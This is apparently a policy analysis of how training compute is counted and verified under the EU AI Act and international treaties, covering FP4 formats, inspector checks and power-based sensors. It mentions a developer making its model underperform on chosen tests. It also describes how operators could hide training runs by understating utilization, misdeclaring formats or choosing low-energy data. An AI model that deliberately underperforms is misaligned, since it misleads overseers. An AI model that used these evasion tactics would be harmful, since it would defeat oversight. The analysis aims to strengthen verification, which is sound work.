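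On a literal reading, a developer might leave integer operations out of the count. If only the forward pass ran in INT8, the count would fall by a third, and runs between 1.0 and 1.5 × 10^25 operations would drop below the EU's threshold. Running all three multiplications of each linear layer in INT8 would remove nearly all operations from the count.

A similar question arises for ternary models, whose parameters are all −1, 0 or 1. When the activations are in BF16, the additions still involve floating-point numbers and clearly count. When the activations are integers too, the forward pass falls outside the literal definition. The backward pass normally still uses floating point, because the small changes to the parameters need more precision.

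Paragraph 125 doesn't settle whether integer operations count. It requires "all operations" to be counted equally regardless of "floating-point precision", which could include integer operations or cover only floating-point formats. A court would probably look at the purpose of the threshold, which doesn't depend on which circuits a chip uses. The ambiguity matters less in practice because a developer who uses the 6ND formula counts every multiplication regardless of number type, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold. Still, a sentence in the guidelines that includes integer operations would remove the doubt.

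The Frontier Model Forum treats integer and floating-point operations alike. Heim and Koessler take the same view and prefer the neutral term "operations", because developers may not always train in floating point.

The American wording, by contrast, is too broad. Computers use integers for memory addresses and for keeping track of steps in a program, so a literal count of integer operations would include work unrelated to the model's mathematics. The word "assignment" in the EU definition is also too broad, since it would cover storing a floating-point number. Counting only matrix multiplications, as Erben and colleagues recommend for the architecture-based approach, avoids both problems.

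### Counting errors and algorithmic progress

Better algorithms and data change the meaning of a FLOP figure faster than a change of number format does. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI. They found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. MIRI adds that newer data appear to show a much faster trend. At threefold a year, each counting error corresponds to a period of progress:

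| Counting choice | Error (factor) | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counting of an FP4 run | 1.2–1.5 too high | 2–5 months |
| The Commission's 30% margin | 1.3 | 3 months |
| Bit-width weighting of a run that is 85% FP4 | 1.8–2.3 too low | 6–9 months |
| FP4 peak with a utilization measured in BF16 | 2.5 too high | 10 months |
| 0.16ND instead of 6ND | 38 too low | more than 3 years |

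If the newer estimates are right, the periods are shorter, and counting FP4 operations equally would reduce a regulator's accuracy no more than leaving a threshold unchanged for a few months. Heim and Koessler make a similar point about training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, and conclude that the exact details of the counting method "are not critical".

The comparison also shows that weighting would correct the smaller of two errors, because narrow formats make each operation only slightly less valuable, while better algorithms make it much more valuable. A regulator who gives FP4 operations less weight but ignores algorithmic progress moves the count further from capability, because an FP4 operation today is probably worth more than a BF16 operation from two years ago. If algorithms improve threefold a year, an FP4 operation worth 0.65 of a current BF16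 operation would be worth almost six BF16 operations from two years earlier. FP4 training is itself an example of algorithmic progress, since it would be almost useless without recent recipes.

Correcting for everything at once would require *effective compute*, the training compute needed to reach the same performance without algorithmic improvements. For instance, a model might have four times the effective compute of GPT-4 as judged by loss. Effective compute accounts for precision automatically, because less valuable operations worsen performance and so lower the figure.

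Heim and Koessler report that companies could use effective compute to decide when to run safety evaluations, and they cite policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024. The companies may have revised those policies since. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it. Researchers haven't agreed on which measure of performance to use, the figure isn't known until after training, and checking it could expose a company's algorithmic secrets. A developer could also make its model do badly on the chosen tests. Weights based on the measured value of a low-precision operation share nearly all these drawbacks and correct for much less.

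### Critics of compute as a measure

Some critics think the choice of weights hardly matters because FLOP is a poor measure in any form. One of them, Hooker (2024), questions whether training compute tracks risk and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept some of the difficulties she raises, but reply that a threshold only has to select models for closer examination.

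A more specific criticism, made in a joint post by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, is that operations at different stages of training add very different amounts of capability. They compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which they believe OpenAI built from GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. The extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, yet the score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. They think spending the same compute on more pre-training would hardly have changed the results.

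The comparison probably exaggerates the value of the extra training, because o1-high also uses more computation on each answer. But the difference between the stages looks far larger than the difference between FP4 and BF16. If a regulator wanted the count to follow capability more closely, weighting reasoning training would help more than weighting precision.

The joint post also describes compute that a total may leave out. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and used 3% of its training compute. A count that covers only DistilBERT misses the compute used to train BERT. The Commission's guidelines exclude the training of such a "parent" model. When a count omits that much compute, a precise weight for each number format would add little accuracy.

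The same writers see no easy way to weight the stages, because researchers poorly understand how much each contributes and how they interact. For example, a reasoning stage may add a lot only when the pre-trained model is already strong. The writers suggest better evaluations and rules for organizations or applications, but still consider training compute useful for identifying models that deserve scrutiny.

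## Checking a declared figure

Regulators who use training compute to select models for scrutiny depend on figures that developers calculate themselves. To check a figure, an inspector needs enough detail to repeat the calculation and at least one record that doesn't come from the same formula, such as a cloud provider's bill or readings from the chips' activity counters.

### What to ask for

Erben and colleagues want developers to be ready to provide the cluster's specifications for each training phase, the measured utilization, the method and assumptions behind the estimate, the training time, and the model's parameter counts and activation patterns. For a run in FP8 or FP4, an inspector also needs to know the share of operations in each format, the peak throughput used to calculate utilization, and whether the count includes recomputed activations.

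| Field | Error it rules out | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Active and total parameters | Counting parameters that a token never uses | High |
| Tokens processed in each stage | Entering the dataset's size or the planned tokens | High |
| Context lengths, with the share of tokens at each | Leaving out attention in long-context training | Medium |
| Chip type, number of chips and hours | Using another chip's peak, or omitting a second cluster | Low |
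| Share of operations in each format | Using the peak of the wrong format | Medium |
| Measured MFU and the peak behind it | Multiplying a utilization by a different peak | Low to medium |
| Recomputation, included or not | Comparing useful operations with a log of all operations | Low |

Erben and colleagues expect developers to guard the model's design and dataset size more closely than hardware utilization. The other ratings are rough guesses. For instance, the share of operations in each format reveals part of the training recipe.

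Dividing a declared total by six gives the product of active parameters and tokens, so a developer that also discloses either number reveals the other. If a regulator only wants to confirm the total, an independent auditor could examine both numbers and report whether six times their product is consistent with it.

In the EU, the Commission could demand most of these fields. Erben and colleagues point to the AI Act's documentation duties and the Commission's power to request information. Casper and colleagues would go further and require an itemized report that outsiders can audit, with a justification for every estimate and exemption, much as companies file financial accounts. Itemizing would also make the dispute over recomputation less important, because a regulator could include or exclude recomputed operations if the developer listed them separately.

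### An invented FP4 run

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model on 20 trillion tokens and declares 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The model has 1 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active. The developer used 1,000 chips for 78 days, or 1.86 million chip-hours. Each chip has a dense peak of 2.5 PFLOP/s (quadrillion operations per second) in BF16 and 10 PFLOP/s in FP4. About 85% of the operations ran in FP4 and the rest in BF16.

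On this cluster, BF16 training would reach an MFU of 45%. Training in FP4 is 1.59 times as fast, the speedup NVIDIA measured, so the developer reports an MFU of 72% against the BF16 peak. Against the FP4 peak, which is four times as high, the same run has an MFU of 18%. An inspector who multiplied 72% by the FP4 peak would get four times the true count, and one who multiplied 18% by the BF16 peak would get a quarter of it.

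With the fields and some hardware records, the inspector can work through four checks:

1. **Find the ceiling.** If every chip had run at its dense FP4 peak for the whole time, the cluster would have done 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Provided the hours are complete, the run must be below the American threshold of 10^26, whatever its format or utilization. The ceiling doesn't settle the EU's threshold of 10^25.
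2. **Repeat the architecture-based count.** The declared figure divided by active parameters and tokens is exactly 6. The developer has therefore left out attention, which is acceptable if the context lengths are short.
3. **Calculate the speed.** Twenty trillion tokens in 1.86 million chip-hours is about 2,980 tokens per second on each chip. At 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, each chip did 1.79 PFLOP/s, which is 72% of the BF16 peak. Dividing by the speedup of 1.59 gives 45%, within the usual range of 20% to 60%. A result far above that range would suggest missing hours or too many declared tokens. A result far below it would suggest inefficient software or work that the declaration leaves out.
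4. **Compare the result with the counters.** At full clock speed, the tensor cores would be active for about 26% of the time, 15% on FP4 work and 11% on BF16 work. Multiplying 26% by the FP4 peak gives 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 45% too high. The highest speed the chip can reach on this mixture of formats is 6.9 PFLOP/s, and using that as the peak gives the correct 1.2 × 10^25.

Of these sources, only the counters could contradict the developer's token count. The third check can show that the declared numbers are consistent with one another, but a developer that invented a plausible set would pass it.

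The table gives the results an inspector would get from different methods and mistakes.

| How the inspector counts the run | Result (10^25 FLOP) | Relative to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND, active parameters | 1.2 | 1 |
| 6ND, all parameters | 12 | 10 |
| Chip-hours, BF16 peak, 45%, speedup of 1.59 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Chip-hours, BF16 peak, 30%, speedup of 1.59 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Chip-hours, BF16 peak, 45% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
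| Chip-hours, sparse BF16 peak, 45% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Chip-hours, FP4 peak, 45% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Chip-hours, sparse FP4 peak, 45% | 6.0 | 5 |
| Bit-width weighting, all operations in FP4 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Bit-width weighting, 15% of operations in BF16 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Weighting by measured value (0.65–0.85) | 0.78–1.0 | 0.65–0.85 |

The architecture-based count exactly matches the estimate with the speedup only because the example's chip-hours were calculated from the same 45% utilization and 1.59 speedup. A real inspector would have to guess both. With the default utilization of 30%, she would get 8.0 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold.

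The BF16 peak without the speedup also puts the model below the threshold, and either FP4 peak puts it well above. The sparse BF16 peak gives a figure close to the true count, which is 20% lower, because doubling the peak happens to roughly make up for the missing speedup. A developer could use the sparse peak, omit the speedup, and still satisfy the Commission's 30% margin, so a figure within the margin doesn't show that the method was sound.

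### Reading a mismatch

An inspector can often identify an error in a declared figure from its size. Each ratio below is the inspector's estimate for the invented run, based on chip-hours, BF16 peak, 45% utilization and the speedup, divided by the developer's declared figure.

| Estimate ÷ declared figure | Likely cause | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Developer counted all parameters | Model configuration, with the experts used per token |
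| 0.2 | Sparse FP4 peak with a BF16 utilization | Datasheet footnotes and the developer's calculation |
| 0.4 | Dense FP4 peak with a BF16 utilization | Tokens per second from the training log |
| 0.75 | Declared figure includes full recomputation | Recomputation settings in the training software |
| 1.6 | BF16 peak without the FP4 speedup | Number format of each layer |
| 2 | A multiplication and an addition counted as one operation | The developer's formula |
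| 4 | Bit-width weighting, or an MFU measured against the FP4 peak multiplied by the BF16 peak | The developer's calculation |
| Above 1, with none of these causes | Undeclared work, repeated steps or lower utilization than assumed | Scheduler records of each job, tokens per second |

If the developer declares only useful operations and the inspector compares that figure with a counter log, full recomputation makes the logged count 1.33 times the declared one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a data-centre operator declares 10^25 FLOP while its chips do 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. That is more than full recomputation normally adds. An inspector who finds a ratio of 1.5 should treat recomputation as at most a partial explanation and ask what the remaining operations were for.

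A ratio of 1.6 could have several causes. The developer may have ignored the FP4 speedup, its chips may have reached 28% utilization instead of 45%, or 37% of the hours may have gone to undeclared work. The first explanation is the easiest to test, because the training software's settings specify the number format of each layer.

Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the developer's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold seems too lenient when the inspector has the fields above. Using any of the wrong peaks in the invented run gives a result within a factor of five of the true count, and a developer could hide nine tenths of a run without exceeding the threshold. A gap of more than about 1.5 times seems a better threshold for asking questions, since a default utilization can easily be wrong by that much,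 and the gap should count as evidence only if it remains unexplained.

### When the developer controls the records

Comparing estimates catches mistakes better than it catches fraud. Erben and colleagues concede that a regulator can only compare the developer's statements with one another unless it or a third party it trusts has access to the hardware.

A cloud provider is the obvious third party to check a declared figure. It has billing data on the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and it can see traffic between machines. It can use this data to estimate an upper limit on a customer's training compute, but a precise figure would need more detailed measurements. The check is weaker if the provider and the developer belong to the same company, or if the developer splits its work among several providers. The EU's legal reach is also limited because about 75% of data centres are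 outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their providers for the data as proof of compliance.

Engineers who worked on a run know roughly how many tokens it processed and which chips it used, so protecting whistleblowers might help expose a false declaration even when its numbers are consistent with each other.

A regulator could also estimate pre-training compute from a model's benchmark scores by running a scaling law in reverse. Erben and colleagues propose this for spot checks on models that appear to be far below the threshold. Better algorithms would make a model appear to have used more compute than it did, so a high score could justify a request for records but could not show that a declaration was false.

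### Checks between rival states

A company subject to a domestic threshold gains by declaring too little compute for a model. A treaty inspector has to consider the opposite incentive, because a state that has promised not to train large models gains by declaring more harmless work than it did. The surplus accounts for chip-hours that the state spent on a secret run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's task into checking that the declared work was done as described, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. Comparing declared work with chip records helps with the second part, which they call compute accounting. They describe three ways of doing it:

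- **Chip-hours.** The inspector divides the declared operations by the chip's peak throughput and an assumed MFU to find how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken, then compares the result with the hours the chips were active.
- **Operations from sensors.** The inspector estimates the operations the chips executed from measurements such as power, and limits how many executed operations each declared one can explain.
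- **Physical signatures.** The inspector checks that the chips' power draw or data traffic over time looks like the declared work.

In the chip-hour method, assuming a high MFU is cautious because the declared work then accounts for fewer hours, which leaves less room to hide a run. But an honest operator with slower software then cannot account for all its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could base the assumption on what similar clusters achieve, or help the operator reach the assumed efficiency, possibly for a fee, since the operator would save on power. They recognize that this help would transfer technology to a rival.

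Number formats make false alarms more likely. If the inspector assumed an MFU of 45% against the FP4 peak in the invented run, the declared 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would account for only 740,000 chip-hours. The other 1.1 million, 60% of the total, would look like hidden work even though the developer had declared everything. The inspector therefore has to use an MFU that FP4 runs achieve against the FP4 peak, which is 18% here.

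Recomputation causes the same problem in the sensor method. If the inspector allowed only one executed operation for each declared one, an honest developer that recomputed every activation could not account for a quarter of its chips' work. Banning recomputation would remove the ambiguity, but Baker and colleagues expect that it would make training substantially less efficient.

Rival states also have to doubt inputs that a domestic regulator would take for granted. A chipmaker in the inspected country might understate its chip's peak performance, so Baker and colleagues suggest testing the chip against known chips, or removing its layers and scanning its circuits. The operator might also list the same job several times, submit code with calculations that it never ran, or claim to have run a model to generate text that it could predict with less computation. The inspector can look for duplicates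 and ask the operator to reproduce intermediate results. Baker and colleagues consider the calculations that were never run hardest to detect, so the inspector would have to rerun parts of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust.

Several proposals would tie the declaration more firmly to the chips:

- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the data change) of all traffic into and out of a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes.
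- *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure processors that attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result with the operations that went into it. Adding up the receipts back to the random starting parameters would give the model's total compute.
- *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could sign measurements of their own activity.

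Receipts would come closest to settling a disputed count, especially if they listed each number format separately. They would have to count each operation only once, and the mechanism that produces them would have to be built into or beside the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such mechanisms and finds that those usable today are of limited use for a treaty, while most of those that would suit one well still need research. Neither hashes nor receipts would reveal a secret data centre.

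Treaty proposals also leave the unit unclear. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set compute thresholds. Their limits for banned training runs range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two also require licensing or monitoring of clusters above a certain speed, which one of them sets at 10^17 FLOP/s. Three of NVIDIA's Rubin chips exceed that speed at their dense FP4 peak, but it takes 25 at their BF16 peak. A limit on speed therefore has to specify a number format. MIRI's example treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22, but MIRI acknowledges that the rules for counting FLOP still need work.

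### How uncertain utilization could hide a run

Understating utilization is the easiest way to hide training because real utilization varies so much. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software.

Suppose the operator of the invented cluster claims that its chips would reach only 30% utilization in BF16, when they would actually reach 45%. At 30%, 1.86 million chip-hours are just enough for a declared FP4 run of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The chips actually finish the run in two thirds of that time, which leaves 620,000 chip-hours. That is enough for a secret run of 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The declaration doesn't look unusual, because 30% is a normal utilization.

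Declaring a false number format can hide compute just as well. Suppose an operator declares a BF16 run of 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 45% utilization, which accounts for every hour. If the operator really trains in FP4, it has capacity for another 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The hidden share would be larger on chips with faster narrow formats. The inspector therefore needs evidence of the format as well as the hours.

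A hidden run is much harder to detect on a large cluster. At the invented run's speed, 10^24 FLOP takes about 155,000 chip-hours. Over 90 days, a cluster of 100,000 such chips has 216 million chip-hours, so a forbidden run of that size would use 0.07% of them. No estimate of utilization is that precise. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP would use only about 7%, and counter readings from large jobs can differ from the software's figures by that much. Compute accounting can therefore rule out a hidden run only if the run would take a large share of the cluster. For lower limits such as MIRI's, inspectors would have to identify what each group of chips was doing.

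### Sensors outside the chip

Inspectors could measure electricity outside the chip to avoid relying on the operator's software. But the power-based estimates from two V100s covered only one number format, and a hostile operator could choose a format and data that need less energy per operation.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much an operator could hide this way. They measured the energy per operation on A100 chips and found that the number format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5. The values in the data changed it by a factor of almost two, with zeros using the least energy. An operator can run its declared work on data that takes less energy to process and use the energy saved for hidden operations. The meter's total still matches that of an honest run on data that takes more energy.

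In the worst case, a power meter could miss hidden work equal to slightly more than the chip's entire capacity in the declared format, even if the inspector had confirmed that format. This worst case combines extremes that a single schedule may not reach, but a real test schedule still hid about two fifths of the chip's capacity. If the inspector also reran the declared work to measure its energy use, the most an operator could hide would fall to about a third. That requires knowing the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no way for inspectors to check it today. With all the restrictions they considered, the limit was about 6%, but one restriction assumed that the hidden work resembled a particular kind of transformer calculation. They tested only one GPU model, which had no FP4 mode, and newer chips with low-energy FP4 operations might allow an operator to hide more.

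Power readings look more useful for recognizing training than for counting operations. The chips in a training run work through each step together, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated power data from a facility whose operator had declared only inference. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

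Of eight ways to disguise training, only extreme changes in the amount of work per step defeated the method. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small training tests, the disguise also raised the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93% to 267%. The extra chip-hours would make the run harder to hide in the accounts.

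*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a similar result for a sensor around a single GPU's power cable. The researchers trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work (in this study, idling and inference). The detector flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways.

Both methods detect training where the operator has declared none. They would not reveal that a declared run was larger than claimed, so the inspector would still need the token count and the chip-hours.

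The current sensor also depends on reference recordings that include all permitted activity and nothing else. When the recording left out idle time, the detector raised an alarm during almost all idle periods, so the inspector would notice the gap. But if the operator secretly ran training during the recording, the detector could learn to treat training as normal and later miss it. The inspector would need to control what runs on the chips during the recording, for example by supplying the programs.
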